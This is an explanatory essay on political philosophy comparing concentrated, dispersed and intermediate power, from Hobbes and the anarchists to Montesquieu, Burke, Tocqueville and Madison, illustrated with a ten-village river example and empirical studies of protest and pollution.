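# Concentrated power, dispersed power and the coalitions in between

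## What concentrated, dispersed and intermediate power mean

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations hold a large share of the ability to decide or to compel. It is dispersed when many actors hold power and none of them can command the others. Political thinkers have argued for centuries about which is better, while thinkers in a third tradition favour intermediate powers. These include lasting organisations such as guilds, towns, churches and trade unions, which stand between the individual and the central authority, and the coalitions that people and organisations form while remaining separate. The argument began with kings and constitutions and now extends to nuclear technology and artificial intelligence, where some fear that a few people could come to need nobody else's cooperation.

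"Power" can mean power *to* do something or power *over* people. Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt described the first. Hobbes took a man's power to be his present means of getting some future good, and Arendt took power to be the human ability to act in concert. Max Weber and Robert Dahl described the second. In Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Theorists still disagree about whether these are one concept or two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) explains. Some treat power over others as one capacity among many, that of imposing one's will, while Hanna Pitkin and others think it a mistake to merge the two.

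People often have to accept power over people to gain the power to get things done. A town that needs a flood wall, for example, cannot build it until somebody can make the residents pay. Much of the dispute about how to arrange power is therefore about how much power over people one must accept to get things done, and whether some arrangements can do as much with less of it. Iris Marion Young gave a reason not to settle this by counting how many people hold power. She argued that power in modern industrial societies is "widely dispersed and diffused", yet domination persists because power is a relation between people, not something that can be shared out. If she is right, dispersing power does not by itself free people from domination.

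### Concentration without centralisation, and the reverse

Centralisation is a separate matter from concentration. It means that decisions come from one point in a hierarchy, whoever controls that point.

Power in the Dutch Republic was concentrated but barely centralised. The Republic was formally a union of seven equal and sovereign provinces, and important measures needed the consent of every province and of the cities inside them. But the provinces differed greatly in wealth. According to *The System of Government*, a chapter in a history of Holland, the quotas of 1612 put Holland's share of the common budget at 57.1 per cent, against 11.4 for Friesland, the next largest, and Holland bore an even larger share of the naval costs. Madison and Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 20* (1787) that when some provinces fell behind on their payments, the willing ones paid without waiting and then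 recovered the money from the others, more than once by military force. They thought this was possible only because one province was stronger than all the rest.

EU trade policy is the opposite case. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates for all the member states, so a foreign government deals with one office. But the Commission cannot make a treaty by itself. According to the Council of the EU's *EU trade agreements*, the Council, where the national governments sit, authorises the talks and gives the Commission directives on their aims and scope. After the talks, it decides whether to sign the agreement and, once the European Parliament has consented, whether to conclude it. The Council mostly votes by qualified majority, according to its *International agreements and the role of the Council*, so no single government can push a decision through. The Commission presumably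 still gains some influence from negotiating, because it knows more than the governments it answers to.

### Two ways in which joint action fails

In a simple example, ten villages lie along one river. The channel silts up every spring, and any village can send a gang to dig. A village that sends a gang loses 3 bushels of grain in lost work, and the digging adds 1 bushel to the harvest of each of the ten villages. If all ten dig, each gains 10 bushels and loses 3, which leaves 7. If nobody digs, each gets nothing. A village that stays at home while the other nine dig gets 9 bushels, and a village that digs alone ends up 2 bushels down. Whatever the others do, a village is 2 bushels better off staying at home. If each village council considers only its own grain, all ten will stay at home, and each will end up 7 bushels worse off than if all had dug.

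The free-rider problem is that each member of a group gains from a joint effort whether or not he contributes, so too few contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* credits David Hume with an explicit and general account. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the whole project fails if he does not do his part. He thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

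Suppose the river now has a lord who takes 5 bushels a year from each of the ten villages. If seven or more refuse, his guards cannot cope, and the villages that refused keep their grain. If fewer refuse, he punishes them, and each ends up 8 bushels worse off than if it had paid. A village that pays loses its 5 bushels either way, so no village gains by leaving others to refuse. Refusing is worth the risk if a village thinks there is a better than 8 in 13 chance, or about 62 per cent, that at least six others will refuse too. All ten villages may hate the levy yet go on paying it for years because none knows what the others intend. This is a coordination problem, in which each party would act if it expected enough others to do so, but cannot be sure that they will.

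Each village would rather leave the digging to the others, but it would join them in refusing the levy. News of what the others plan to do therefore affects the two decisions differently. Hearing that nine gangs are on their way to the channel gives the tenth village no reason to send its own, and a reason not to if nine can nearly finish the job. Hearing that nine villages will refuse the levy is enough to make the tenth refuse too. The remedies also differ. People use fines, fences or shame against free-riding, and fines require paying inspectors. A coordination problem may need only a bell, or a meeting at which everyone hears everyone else promise. Mancur Olson's model of groups starts from free-riding, and Barry Weingast's model of limited government starts from coordination. Many real disputes involve both problems, as when every village wants a single water rota but each wants the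 one that serves it first.

Protests are a good place to study whether people face a free-rider problem or a coordination problem. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,200 students at a Hong Kong university before the yearly 1 July march for democracy. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their classmates planned to go. Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high became more likely to. This free-rider pattern was surprising because recent models had mostly assumed a coordination problem. The researchers expect coordination to matter more in a single decisive protest that ends with either the dictator or the movement crushed, whereas the Hong Kong march took place every year under a government that at the time still protected the right to associate.

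Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, showed 1,464 potential participants in German right-wing rallies and left-wing counter-rallies either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout. On the left, a high forecast for their own side raised the share who were certain they would attend by 5.8 percentage points. On the right, it lowered that share by 6.1 points. These are stated intentions, which take less effort than attending. The left-wing activists knew more people who went to rallies and said they enjoyed rallies more, which is a plausible reason for the difference. If so, ties among members can turn a free-rider problem into something closer to a coordination problem, which is easier to solve. An aligned group, one whose members share enough aims or rules of conduct to act together, would then have an advantage over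 a crowd of strangers with the same interests.

### Three ways to govern the river

Suppose first that one water lord owns the sluices and commands the guards. He can order out ten gangs on the same morning and punish any village that sends none, so the channel gets dug. In a flood he can open the gates within the hour, without asking anyone. But the same guards collect the levy, and only his own restraint or the villages' resistance limits how high it goes. To stay in power he needs only a winning coalition, the set of supporters whose backing keeps him there, and this may be no more than the guards and three upstream villages. He can divide and rule by taking water from the villages at the bottom of the river and sharing it with those at the top, who then have no reason to join a refusal. He may also be wrong about the embankment and have nobody near him who dares to tell him.

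If ten villages are independent, nobody can rob them all at once. Each village knows its own soil, and a foolish council ruins only its own village, while the other nine learn from its mistakes. But the channel they share silts up, and whatever one village dumps into the water flows down to the next.

Brazil offers a close real counterpart. Its counties control zoning near rivers, and splits raised their number from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) compares these shifting borders with 5,989 measurements of river water. Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent for each kilometre closer a river came to the border where it left a county, and by 3 per cent for each extra border it crossed. Satellite images of night-time lights suggest a likely reason: local authorities let more people settle by the river at the downstream end,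 where the pollution harms the neighbours. In the United States, Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* estimates that free-riding by states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act lowered water quality by about 4 per cent. On this evidence, independence does some harm on a shared river, but less than the bushel arithmetic would suggest.

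The remaining possibility is a league, in which each village keeps its own council and ditches but sends a delegate to a body that has authority over the main channel only. The league fixes the digging days, fines villages that send no workers, and shares out water in a drought. This is called nested governance, in which local bodies run their own affairs and higher bodies settle what the local ones cannot. The league also reduces Hume's problem, since ten delegates who meet every month can know each other's minds and a thousand farmers cannot. If there is also a lord, the league becomes an intermediate body between him and the farmers. Villages can find out at its meetings who else would refuse the levy, which makes the league a countervailing power, one able to resist or bargain with another.

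Its weaknesses are less dramatic than the lord's, and probably more common. It is slow. It is also open to capture, in which a partial interest takes control of an institution meant to serve a wider group. Three rich villages upstream, for example, may fill its offices and write the rota to suit themselves. Or it may achieve little. Brazil set up committees for its river basins so that upstream and downstream counties could negotiate, and *Inter-jurisdictional coordination in the management of natural resources* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2009) found mixed results. Organic pollution appeared to fall, while dissolved oxygen, the paper's measure of a river's overall health, hardly changed. The committees seemed to do most where upstream and downstream politicians were already politically close, and it is less clear what a forum does for people who are far from agreement.

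### Four tests

Four questions allow a comparison between arrangements as different as a water league and a nuclear treaty:

1. Can the arrangement act, both in routine matters and in an emergency?
2. Can a private or partial interest capture it?
3. Can it correct its mistakes, including mistakes in its own rules?
4. Can those who live under it resist?

The Dutch Republic, as Madison and Hamilton portrayed it, did badly on all four. It could act in a crisis only by breaking its own rules, as when it made peace in 1648 without Zeeland's consent. Foreign ministers lobbied provinces and cities one at a time, which delayed a treaty by a year in 1726. Four extraordinary assemblies met to reform the constitution, and none reached agreement. The small provinces were formally equal to Holland but could not resist its soldiers.

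They argued that when a constitution is too weak for an emergency, somebody has a reason to seize the powers needed, and nobody can know beforehand whether he will stop there. They suspected that tyranny has grown more often out of such seizures than out of the full use of large powers lawfully granted. If they were right, defenders of dispersed power must also care whether a government is able to act.

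### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorist can work out what follows from stated assumptions. In the river example, a single village never gains by digging, but if the benefit of a gang rises from 1 bushel per village to 4, it always does. This helps show which facts matter, but it does not establish what those facts are. In the model, a village must be 62 per cent confident before it refuses the levy, but the model does not show how confident real villages are. Real people are also neither perfectly rational nor purely selfish, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding treats the search for solutions as an empirical matter rather than a calculation in game theory.

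Experimenters can separate cause from coincidence. Cantoni and colleagues point out that scholars usually study protest movements after they have become large and successful, and have to ask people what they believed at the time once the outcome is known. They avoided both problems by handing out information at random before the march. But their findings concern students at one university deciding about one march, and nobody can assign constitutions at random.

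Historians can follow a whole arrangement of power over generations, including moves that no modeller would have thought of, but a few detailed cases can support several interpretations. Madison and Hamilton, for example, called experience "the oracle of truth" and concluded from it that a government over governments cannot work, but they were campaigning for a new constitution at the time. The Dutch union they called imbecile had by then lasted more than two hundred years, and a reader with other aims could have asked what held it together.

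A researcher can use statistics to compare many cases at once, but places that divide power usually differ in other ways from those that do not. Brazilian counties, for example, do not split at random, so Lipscomb and Mobarak compared readings from each monitoring station before and after a split. Among the counties that split, they also compared places where the border had moved far with places where it had barely moved, and they checked that the pollution pattern was absent in the years before the split. They could do this because Brazil had created about fifteen hundred new counties in twenty years. There are far fewer constitutions and weapons programmes, so anyone who compares them statistically has to rely more on assumptions.

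## Philosophical arguments for a single centre and for full dispersal

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English civil wars were ending, that peace requires one undivided authority. He most feared what neighbours do to one another when nobody governs them. Two centuries later the anarchists argued that any such authority will entrench itself, so communities should govern themselves. They shared Hobbes's distrust of what people do with power over others, but they most feared those who govern.

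### Hobbes's case for one sovereign

In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. So nobody can rely on his own strength for safety, and nobody has much reason to plant a field that others may seize. Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever lived like this, but he thought civil war gave his readers a fair idea of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made an argument related to Hobbes's about technologies that would let a few people kill millions.

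People could promise one another to keep the peace, but Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", because the first to disarm has no assurance that the rest will follow. This is partly the coordination problem of the villages and the levy, since he thought reasonable people would lay down their arms if others did too. It is also partly a free-rider problem, because pride and greed tempt people to go on robbing neighbours who have disarmed.

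In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argued that people cannot protect themselves without a permanent ruler. He thought a small band would be unsafe because a few extra fighters would give an enemy enough advantage to encourage an attack. A large crowd is no safer if everyone in it follows his own judgement, because its members get in each other's way and "a very few that agree together" can subdue them. They could appoint a commander for one war, but once the enemy is beaten, their differing interests lead them to fight each other. Hobbes thought bees and ants could live together without a ruler because each one's own good is the same as the group's, and they do not compete for honour or think they could govern better than the others.

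Hobbes's solution was that everyone should agree with everyone else to hand over their power to one man or one assembly, and to treat that ruler's acts as their own. He preferred a monarch, but his argument requires only a single point of final decision, which could be a parliament. His argument for centralisation therefore leaves open how many people share in the decisions.

Hobbes gave two reasons against dividing sovereign authority. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* he argued that its main powers depend on one another. A sovereign who gives up the army cannot enforce his judges' rulings, and one who gives up taxation cannot pay the army. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons each held a share of these powers. His second reason, in *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, was that if the law binds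 the sovereign, somebody must be able to judge whether he has broken it and punish him if he has. That judge would then be the real sovereign and would need a judge in turn, and so on without end.

Hobbes also disliked independent bodies inside the state. He compared the great number of corporations to worms in a man's entrails, because each was a lesser commonwealth inside the greater one. The word then covered chartered towns and guilds as well as companies. He counted them among the less serious diseases of a state, along with cities able to raise their own armies, monopolists who gather up its treasure, and popular generals such as Julius Caesar. All of these have enough money, men or loyalty to act against the sovereign. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, contrasts this with the view of Francis Bacon, who had employed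 Hobbes as a secretary. Bacon imagined a learned society that would decide for itself which discoveries to share with the ruler.

Hobbes's endless chain of judges follows only if every check has to come from a higher authority. Two bodies can block each other without either commanding the other, and James Madison later hoped to restrain the American government this way. In 1689 England barred its king from raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent, and it did not return to the wars of the 1640s. Hobbes could reply that king and Parliament acting together were one sovereign, but then a state with one sovereign can still contain much of the mutual checking he warned against.

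### What protects subjects from the sovereign

Hobbes himself raised the objection that subjects are at the mercy of the passions of whoever holds unlimited power. He had already argued that the sovereign cannot break a contract with his subjects, because they make their agreement with each other and not with him. In Hobbes's account they have also authorised everything the sovereign does, so he may act wickedly but cannot, strictly speaking, do them an injustice. This conclusion concerns the meaning of "injustice" and does not protect subjects from a sovereign who harms them.

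Hobbes defended absolute rule partly by arguing that the worst a government can do to the people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. Even if that were true, it would show only that absolute rule is better than war. Most people would prefer limited government to either. Hobbes can rule out limited government only by showing that limits lead to war, and that argument depends on his doubtful claims about divided power.

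He also argued that a sovereign gains nothing by weakening his subjects, because his strength depends on theirs. This argument holds only to the extent that the ruler needs the people he is tempted to rob. The water lord can do without the villages furthest downstream, and a ruler with an oil field and foreign mercenaries needs even fewer of his subjects.

Finally, subjects keep a few rights. Hobbes held that nobody can sign away the right to defend his own body, so even a justly condemned man may refuse an order to kill himself. He also held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. These rights limit what a subject owes, but they do little to restrain a sovereign, because a condemned man who exercises his right to resist still has to do so alone.

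Hobbes's own premises make the difficulty worse. If a few people who agree can subdue a scattered multitude, then a sovereign and his guards can subdue their subjects, especially if he has dissolved the towns and corporations through which the subjects might have reached an agreement. John Locke similarly argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that it is foolish for people to seek protection from one another by submitting to an absolute ruler, which he compared to guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

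### The anarchist case for self-governing communities

Pierre-Joseph Proudhon in France and Peter Kropotkin, a Russian exile, wanted no sovereign at all. Their main rivals on the left were the Marxists, who planned for workers to seize the state, use it to transform society, and then let it wither away. The anarchists doubted that it would wither. In Cosmos Institute's summary, they held that concentrated power always reproduces itself, so a workers' state would only produce a new ruling class of bureaucrats and party officials. Officials who control jobs, information and the police can use them to keep that control. Some rulers have given up power freely, so "always" is too strong, but the anarchists needed only to show that nobody should count on it. In an essay otherwise hostile to them, Cosmos Institute concedes that the record of twentieth-century communism suggests they had a point.

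Murray Bookchin, a twentieth-century American social theorist, proposed a replacement for the state. Citizens in each municipality would debate and vote directly in an assembly, which would oversee land use, the local economy and the administration. The municipalities would federate to deal with regional matters, sending delegates whom the assemblies could instruct and recall, but ultimate sovereignty would stay local.

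This answers part of Hobbes's argument. The people in his helpless crowd each follow their own judgement, whereas neighbours in an assembly can argue, vote and act on the result. His argument is harder to answer for relations between assemblies. A federation of the river villages would still have to fine any village that sent no diggers. If the village assembly may lawfully ignore the fine, the free-rider problem returns. If the federation can make the village pay, some authority has moved from the villages to the federation, and the villages must find a way to stop it growing.

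Cosmos Institute also objects that Kropotkin and Bookchin defined a community by where people live, although a decision may affect people who live elsewhere. It adds that an organised or articulate minority can capture an assembly, because the people who attend meetings are not a random sample of those affected by its decisions. Bookchin's power of recall restrains delegates, but it does not help against a clique that dominates the assembly itself. Even an uncaptured assembly may be oppressive because, as Alexis de Tocqueville noticed, neighbours can press one another to conform.

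### Marx's reply about production

In Cosmos Institute's paraphrase, Karl Marx argued against Proudhon that changing who owns production cannot decentralise it if the process itself requires central direction. An electricity grid is a modern example. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so somebody in a control room must tell power stations when to start and stop. The grid would still need the control room if every town owned an equal share of it.

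Kropotkin gave a partial answer in *The Conquest of Bread* (1892), pointing out that Europe's railway companies ran trains across the continent by mutual agreement, without a central authority. So a large system may need less central direction than it appears to. But there were few enough companies to bargain with one another, unlike Hume's thousand neighbours, and each company ran its own lines as a strict hierarchy.

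Later writers in the same tradition suggested doing without technologies that need central direction. Lewis Mumford distinguished tools that individuals can understand and maintain from large systems that make people serve their operation. Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest writing in the 1970s, proposed capping vehicle speeds at 15 miles per hour. He argued that cars reshape cities until walking becomes impossible, and that a government can break up an ordinary monopoly more easily than it can make such a city walkable again. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers instead to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves.

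Some activists want small, community-owned AI models to replace the large ones that companies build. In an essay, Cosmos Institute objects that society would then lose whatever only large systems can provide, possibly including public goods such as AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Somebody would also have to pay for shared computers, set common standards and settle disputes over data, and the institute doubts that communities have the money, skill or legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement.

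Marx's reply is sound where production needs central direction, but it proves only a need for centralisation. The towns can elect the grid's controller, read her instructions and dismiss her, so she need not hold concentrated power over it. The anarchists would still have grounds for worry, because a controller can cut off a town in a minute and the towns may need months to replace her.

### Groups without formal structure

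In "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay that began as a talk in 1970, the American political scientist and feminist Jo Freeman wrote about the women's liberation movement, in which many groups had rejected leaders and formal rules on principle. She thought this suited small groups that met to talk about their lives, but caused trouble when the same groups tried to get something done.

Freeman argued that every group that meets for any length of time has a structure. Its members differ in talent, confidence and background, and some of them are friends. The friends talk between meetings, listen to one another more attentively and tend to arrive already agreed. If the group has no written rules for making decisions, only they know how it makes them. Freeman called such people an elite, by which she meant a small group with power over a larger one to which it belongs, usually without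 being answerable to it and often without its knowledge or consent. They need not have conspired, or even noticed that they hold this power. But because nobody appointed them, nobody can dismiss them, and the other members cannot easily complain about power that the group does not officially recognise.

The same thing happened with spokeswomen. The movement chose none, so journalists picked women who were already well known. The other members resented this but had no way to replace them, and these spokeswomen, under attack from their own side, had less and less reason to care what the movement thought.

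Freeman wanted groups to delegate particular tasks to particular people by a democratic procedure and hold those people responsible to the group, without returning to ordinary hierarchy. She thought groups should spread authority among as many members as is reasonable, match tasks to ability and interest, and rotate the tasks, though not so fast that nobody learns the job. Everyone should get information often and have equal access to the group's resources, such as a printing press or a darkroom. Freeman knew that friendships would survive these changes. But when a group has formal offices, rival circles of friends have to compete for those offices in the open, and the other members can choose between the circles.

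Her evidence was her own experience of one movement, so it does not show how often informal elites form or how well her rules restrain them. Still, the process she described requires only that some members are friends and others are not. It weakens the anarchist case more than Marx's reply does, because it can happen in a group of twenty people who produce nothing.

Some anarchists accept much of this. In the self-published essay *Against Decentralism*, Ajesiroo (2023) points out that feudal nobles kept kings in check but did nothing for the serfs by doing so. A society made entirely of flat, self-governing co-operatives could likewise let people go hungry if they had nothing to offer in exchange. Ajesiroo's remedy is education, on the theory that people who learn to recognise domination will not put up with it. That may help, but everyone's freedom would then depend on the population keeping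 the right convictions.

### Gathering only the power one can protect

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, warns against relying on people's convictions in this way in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026). In his story, a wise king governs so well that citizens of neighbouring countries move to his kingdom. The newcomers strengthen it against foreign armies but not against plots at court. A noble poisons the king and rules the enlarged kingdom as a tyrant. If the king had been less successful, the tyrant would have had a smaller country to rule.

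Habryka concludes that anyone planning to concentrate power for a good cause should first work out whether they can protect it from corruption and from adversaries. He accepts some centralisation, granting that a single owner may look after a lake better than twenty companies that all pollute it. He admires George Washington for giving up personal power in favour of a system better able to defend his principles. But he rejects the assumption that an organisation will stay on course because its members are good people. A founder with no better plan may be wiser to leave a patchwork of small groups, which will get less done but will not all fail together.

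One of his examples is his own field, AI safety. He estimates that more than half of its talent works at the companies that build the most capable models, and he believes the whole field's sense of how hard the problem is has come to depend on those companies' incentives. He thinks scholars in several older fields, each working in its own way, would probably have reasoned less well but been harder to hijack.

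One weakness of the test is that the person who wants the power is also the one applying the test. A commenter on the post observed that no good leader believes at the time that he is taking too much. A day later, Habryka published the converse principle in *Let goodness conquer all that it can defend*, which defended the colonisation of North America as worth its horrors. Several readers raised another problem, objecting that he was judging the conquest by the values of the side that won. A founder who can keep power safe may still have no right to it, and defences that keep out usurpers may also keep out people with a just complaint.

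In the reply most relevant to dispersal, a commenter argued that Habryka had the danger backwards, because uncoordinated people are usually easier to co-opt in a conflict. The Spanish conquistadors played the peoples of the Americas against each other, and the Persian Empire paid Greek cities to fight other Greeks. This is divide and rule, and Hobbes had made much the same point about a crowd and the few who agree. Habryka largely accepted the argument. He answered that his target was the loose movement that takes its direction from a shared mood and from whichever thinker has the most prestige, because it is both poorly coordinated and easy to take over. That is close to Freeman's structureless group, and his remedies resemble hers. He would feel better about his own movement if it had formal membership and something like courts, though he also thinks it might have done better to grow less.

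The history the commenter cites is mixed. The Spanish did use local enemies against the Aztecs, but they crippled the highly centralised Inca Empire by seizing its emperor, Atahualpa. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to seize, and much of their territory stayed independent until the nineteenth century. So dispersal makes a people harder to defeat by capturing a leader, but an enemy can still make a separate deal with each group. Some of the Greek cities dealt with that danger by forming a league. When the Persians invaded in 480 BC, about thirty cities swore to fight together and put their forces under Spartan command. They won, and each city went on governing itself.

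## Philosophical arguments for groups between the individual and the centre

Montesquieu, Edmund Burke and Alexis de Tocqueville argued that people need lasting groups even in peacetime, because a ruler can easily control subjects who have no practice in acting together. Montesquieu relied mainly on nobles and courts, Burke on political parties, and Tocqueville on associations that any citizen could found or join. James Madison, writing half a century before Tocqueville, feared organised groups and hoped that a large country would keep them weak.

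### Montesquieu on obstacles to a king

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) Montesquieu, a French nobleman and former judge, distinguished monarchy, in which one person rules by fixed laws, from despotism, in which one person rules as he pleases. Writers in Aristotle's tradition had treated despotism as a monarchy gone wrong, usually because of a bad king. As Annelien de Dijn explains in *Civil Society in the History of Ideas* (2007), Montesquieu thought that power would tempt any ruler, good or bad, to go beyond the law, so a monarchy needs permanent barriers. These barriers, which he called intermediate powers, were above all the nobility, but also the clergy, the chartered towns and the law courts. He predicted that a king who abolished their privileges would end up with either a popular state or a despotism.

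Montesquieu's intermediate bodies had no share in sovereignty. He called them subordinate and dependent, and left the king as the source of all power. They restrained the king because he had to govern through them. A royal order had no effect until a provincial governor, a town council or a court acted on it, and any of them could delay, query or ignore it. De Dijn calls this institutionalised insubordination. Montesquieu's example was the Viscount Dorte, whom the king ordered to take part in the massacre of French Protestants in 1572. Dorte refused because killing innocent people would dishonour him.

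Dorte's refusal avoids Hobbes's endless chain of judges because he only declined to help, without judging or punishing the king. The king then had to find somebody else or give up.

The same obstacles can stop good orders. In the decades after Montesquieu's death, French nobles and courts used them against ministers who wanted the privileged to pay more tax. He seems to have accepted this kind of drawback. He said he was no partisan of the clergy's privileges, and the same book contains a bitter protest against the Inquisition in Spain and Portugal. Yet he thought the Church in both countries worth keeping as the only remaining barrier to arbitrary power. He argued that despotism does so much harm that even a bad institution does good by limiting it.

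Montesquieu treated England as an exception because the English had abolished nearly all their intermediate powers and protected their liberty by dividing power at the centre, between king and Parliament. He warned that if this division failed, they would become one of the most enslaved peoples on earth, because they had no other protection.

### Burke's defence of party

In *Thoughts on the Cause of the Present Discontents* (1770), Burke, a member of Parliament, accused the court of George III of building a following in the House of Commons with offices, pensions and contracts. He thought the House had kept all its legal powers but no longer controlled anybody, because its members now supported whichever ministers the court chose. The court's friends also taught that all political parties were factions, and that the king should pick ministers individually for their ability. Burke thought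 this doctrine suited the court because it left each politician to deal with the court alone.

Burke argued for parties on the grounds that men who are linked together can pass on an alarm quickly, work out what their opponents intend and resist with their combined strength. Dispersed men cannot be sure of reaching one another, do not know each other's principles or talents, and have never tried to act together. A man of great ability can therefore achieve nothing alone, he thought, while even the most ordinary member of a party adds to its influence. "When bad men combine, the good must associate," he wrote, or they will fall one at a time. He had little patience with the politician who always votes according to his conscience and makes fine speeches against every abuse but never changes anything.

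Burke defined a party as a body of men who work together to promote the national interest on a particular principle they all agree on. He thought its members should try to win office together and refuse any offer of power that left out the rest. This refusal protects them against divide and rule. In the river example, the equivalent is each village promising not to accept a lower levy for itself alone. The refusal also gives the public something to check, because people can see when a politician abandons his friends and whether he received a well-paid post at the same moment, even though they can't tell whether he is following his conscience.

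Burke did not require party members to agree about everything. He thought most public business depends on a few general principles, so a man who has chosen his party well should agree with it nine times out of ten, and can dissent on the tenth without breaking it up. He also admitted that parties often become narrow and bigoted and lose sight of the general good. He compared a party man to an officer in a fortress with unhealthy air, who must look after his health but may not desert.

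Burke's fortress comparison assumes that he is on the right side. Combination makes a group more effective whatever it wants, and the court's followers were also a well-organised party. Burke's test is whether a party aims at the national interest, but every party claims that it does. He was also writing on behalf of his own party, which was out of office. He does establish the narrower point that a side which gives up organisation on principle cannot match one that is already organised, and this is hard to dispute.

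### Tocqueville on equal and isolated citizens

Burke's political friends were few enough to know one another, and some of them owned much of a county. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville asked what could restrain a government in a country without such people. He wrote that each great landowner in an aristocracy is the head of a permanent, compulsory association of everyone who depends on him, and a handful of these men can obstruct a king. Citizens of a democracy are "independent and feeble", and none can oblige the others to help, so they have to learn to help each other voluntarily.

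Tocqueville thought Americans had learned to form associations better than anyone. He expected to find the government leading a new undertaking in France, a man of rank in England, and an association in the United States. When he first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly promised not to drink spirits, he took it for a joke and wondered why they could not drink water at home. He later decided that they were setting an example, as a great lord does when he dresses plainly to discourage luxury. In France, he thought, each of them would have separately petitioned the government to watch the public houses.

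Tocqueville argued that equality makes associations both necessary and hard to form. A few nobles can meet, get to know each other and settle on rules. An association of weak people has to be large, and its future members are busy, scattered and unaware of one another. He valued newspapers because they let people who have had the same idea separately find each other and keep in touch without meeting. He valued political associations as schools. People join them without risking money, learn how a large body keeps order, and then use those lessons in business and charity. He added that if a government allows some associations and forbids others, people cannot tell beforehand which are safe, so they stay away from all of them.

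Tocqueville also thought it was often easier to assemble ten thousand people for a public purpose than one thousand, because people in small groups do not see what they would gain by combining. Hume thought larger numbers made agreement harder, but his example was a job that each person would rather leave to others. Tocqueville's remark fits causes that depend on numbers, such as a petition or a boycott, where each new member gives the next more reason to join.

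Tocqueville expected that if people did not form associations, the state would take over the work, and that people who no longer practised cooperation would then need it to do still more. Later in the book, he described where this might end. He found the words "despotism" and "tyranny" unsuitable because the government he imagined would be mild. It would provide for people's needs, manage their main concerns and cover society with a network of small, complicated, uniform rules. It would seldom force anyone to act, but it would constantly get in the way of action and keep adults in permanent childhood. It might well be elected, with citizens leaving their dependence just long enough to choose a master. Tocqueville thought this much better than an unelected government, but he doubted that people who had stopped managing their own small affairs would choose their rulers well.

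Tocqueville did not want the nobility back, and thought nobody could restore it. In its place he proposed associations rich and strong enough that a government could not crush one quietly. He also wanted groups of citizens to take over part of the administration. In an aristocracy, many local officials owed their position to birth, so the king could not dismiss them at will. Tocqueville thought election could make officials equally independent. He also wanted a free press, through which a wronged person could appeal to the whole nation, and strong courts, which have to hear a complaint however weak the person who brings it.

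Much of this is prediction, and the record since then is mixed. The Nordic countries do not fit his vicious circle well, because their governments provide a great deal and their citizens still join associations at some of the highest rates in the world. Associations do not always defend liberty either. In interwar Germany, the Nazi party recruited faster in towns with more clubs. Neither case refutes his point that isolated people are weak, because that point does not imply that organised people are good.

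### Madison on keeping factions weak

Madison started from the danger that organised groups may do harm. In *The Federalist 10* (1787) he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He thought a constitution could only control the effects of faction, because removing its causes would require either abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. Differences in property alone would keep producing factions.

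In Federalist No. 10, James Madison feared a majority with an unjust aim much more than a minority faction, which could obstruct the government and disturb the peace but could be outvoted. The danger was greatest in a small democracy, where all the citizens meet in one place and nothing stops a majority from agreeing to rob the rest. His remedy was a large republic with elected representatives. A large republic contains more interests, so no single one is likely to have a majority.

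Suppose each of the ten river villages has 100 households. In three villages 60 households are in debt, and in the other seven 30 are. If every village governs itself, the debtors in three villages can vote to cancel all debts. If the villages form one republic, only 390 of its 1,000 households are in debt, so the debtors lose the vote. But if seven villages have 60 debtors each and three have 30, the republic has 510 debtors, and creditors lose even in the three villages where they used to be safe. A larger republic protects people only from factions that have a majority in some places but not overall.

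Madison's second argument was that even if a majority in a large country shares an unjust aim, its members will find it difficult "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison". Burke had described the same condition as helplessness and wanted to rescue the court's opponents from it, but Madison saw it as a way to restrain would-be oppressors.

But distance separates just majorities as well as unjust ones. Madison answered that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust one another, and do so more as their numbers grow, so distance hinders wicked plans more than honest ones. This is not very convincing, because few majorities believe they are acting unjustly. Madison's own examples of wicked projects include paper money and the abolition of debts, which many American debtors of the 1780s presumably regarded as relief. Distance also hinders small groups much less. The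 510 debtors have to find each other across ten villages, while a dozen large creditors can meet over dinner. A republic built to Madison's plan may therefore guard well against majorities but poorly against a rich minority that most voters never notice.

*The Federalist 51* (1788), which Madison probably wrote though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, argues that written limits on each branch of government are not enough. The people who run each branch need the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The legislature is naturally the strongest branch, so the constitution divides it into two houses. The state and federal governments also watch each other.

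Madison agreed with Burke and Tocqueville that good intentions are not enough to restrain power, and that somebody else must be able to resist it. Like Tocqueville, he wanted to keep many local governments. He thought a variety of interests and religious sects protected minorities, so he wanted there to be too many groups for any one to rule, and had no wish to abolish them.

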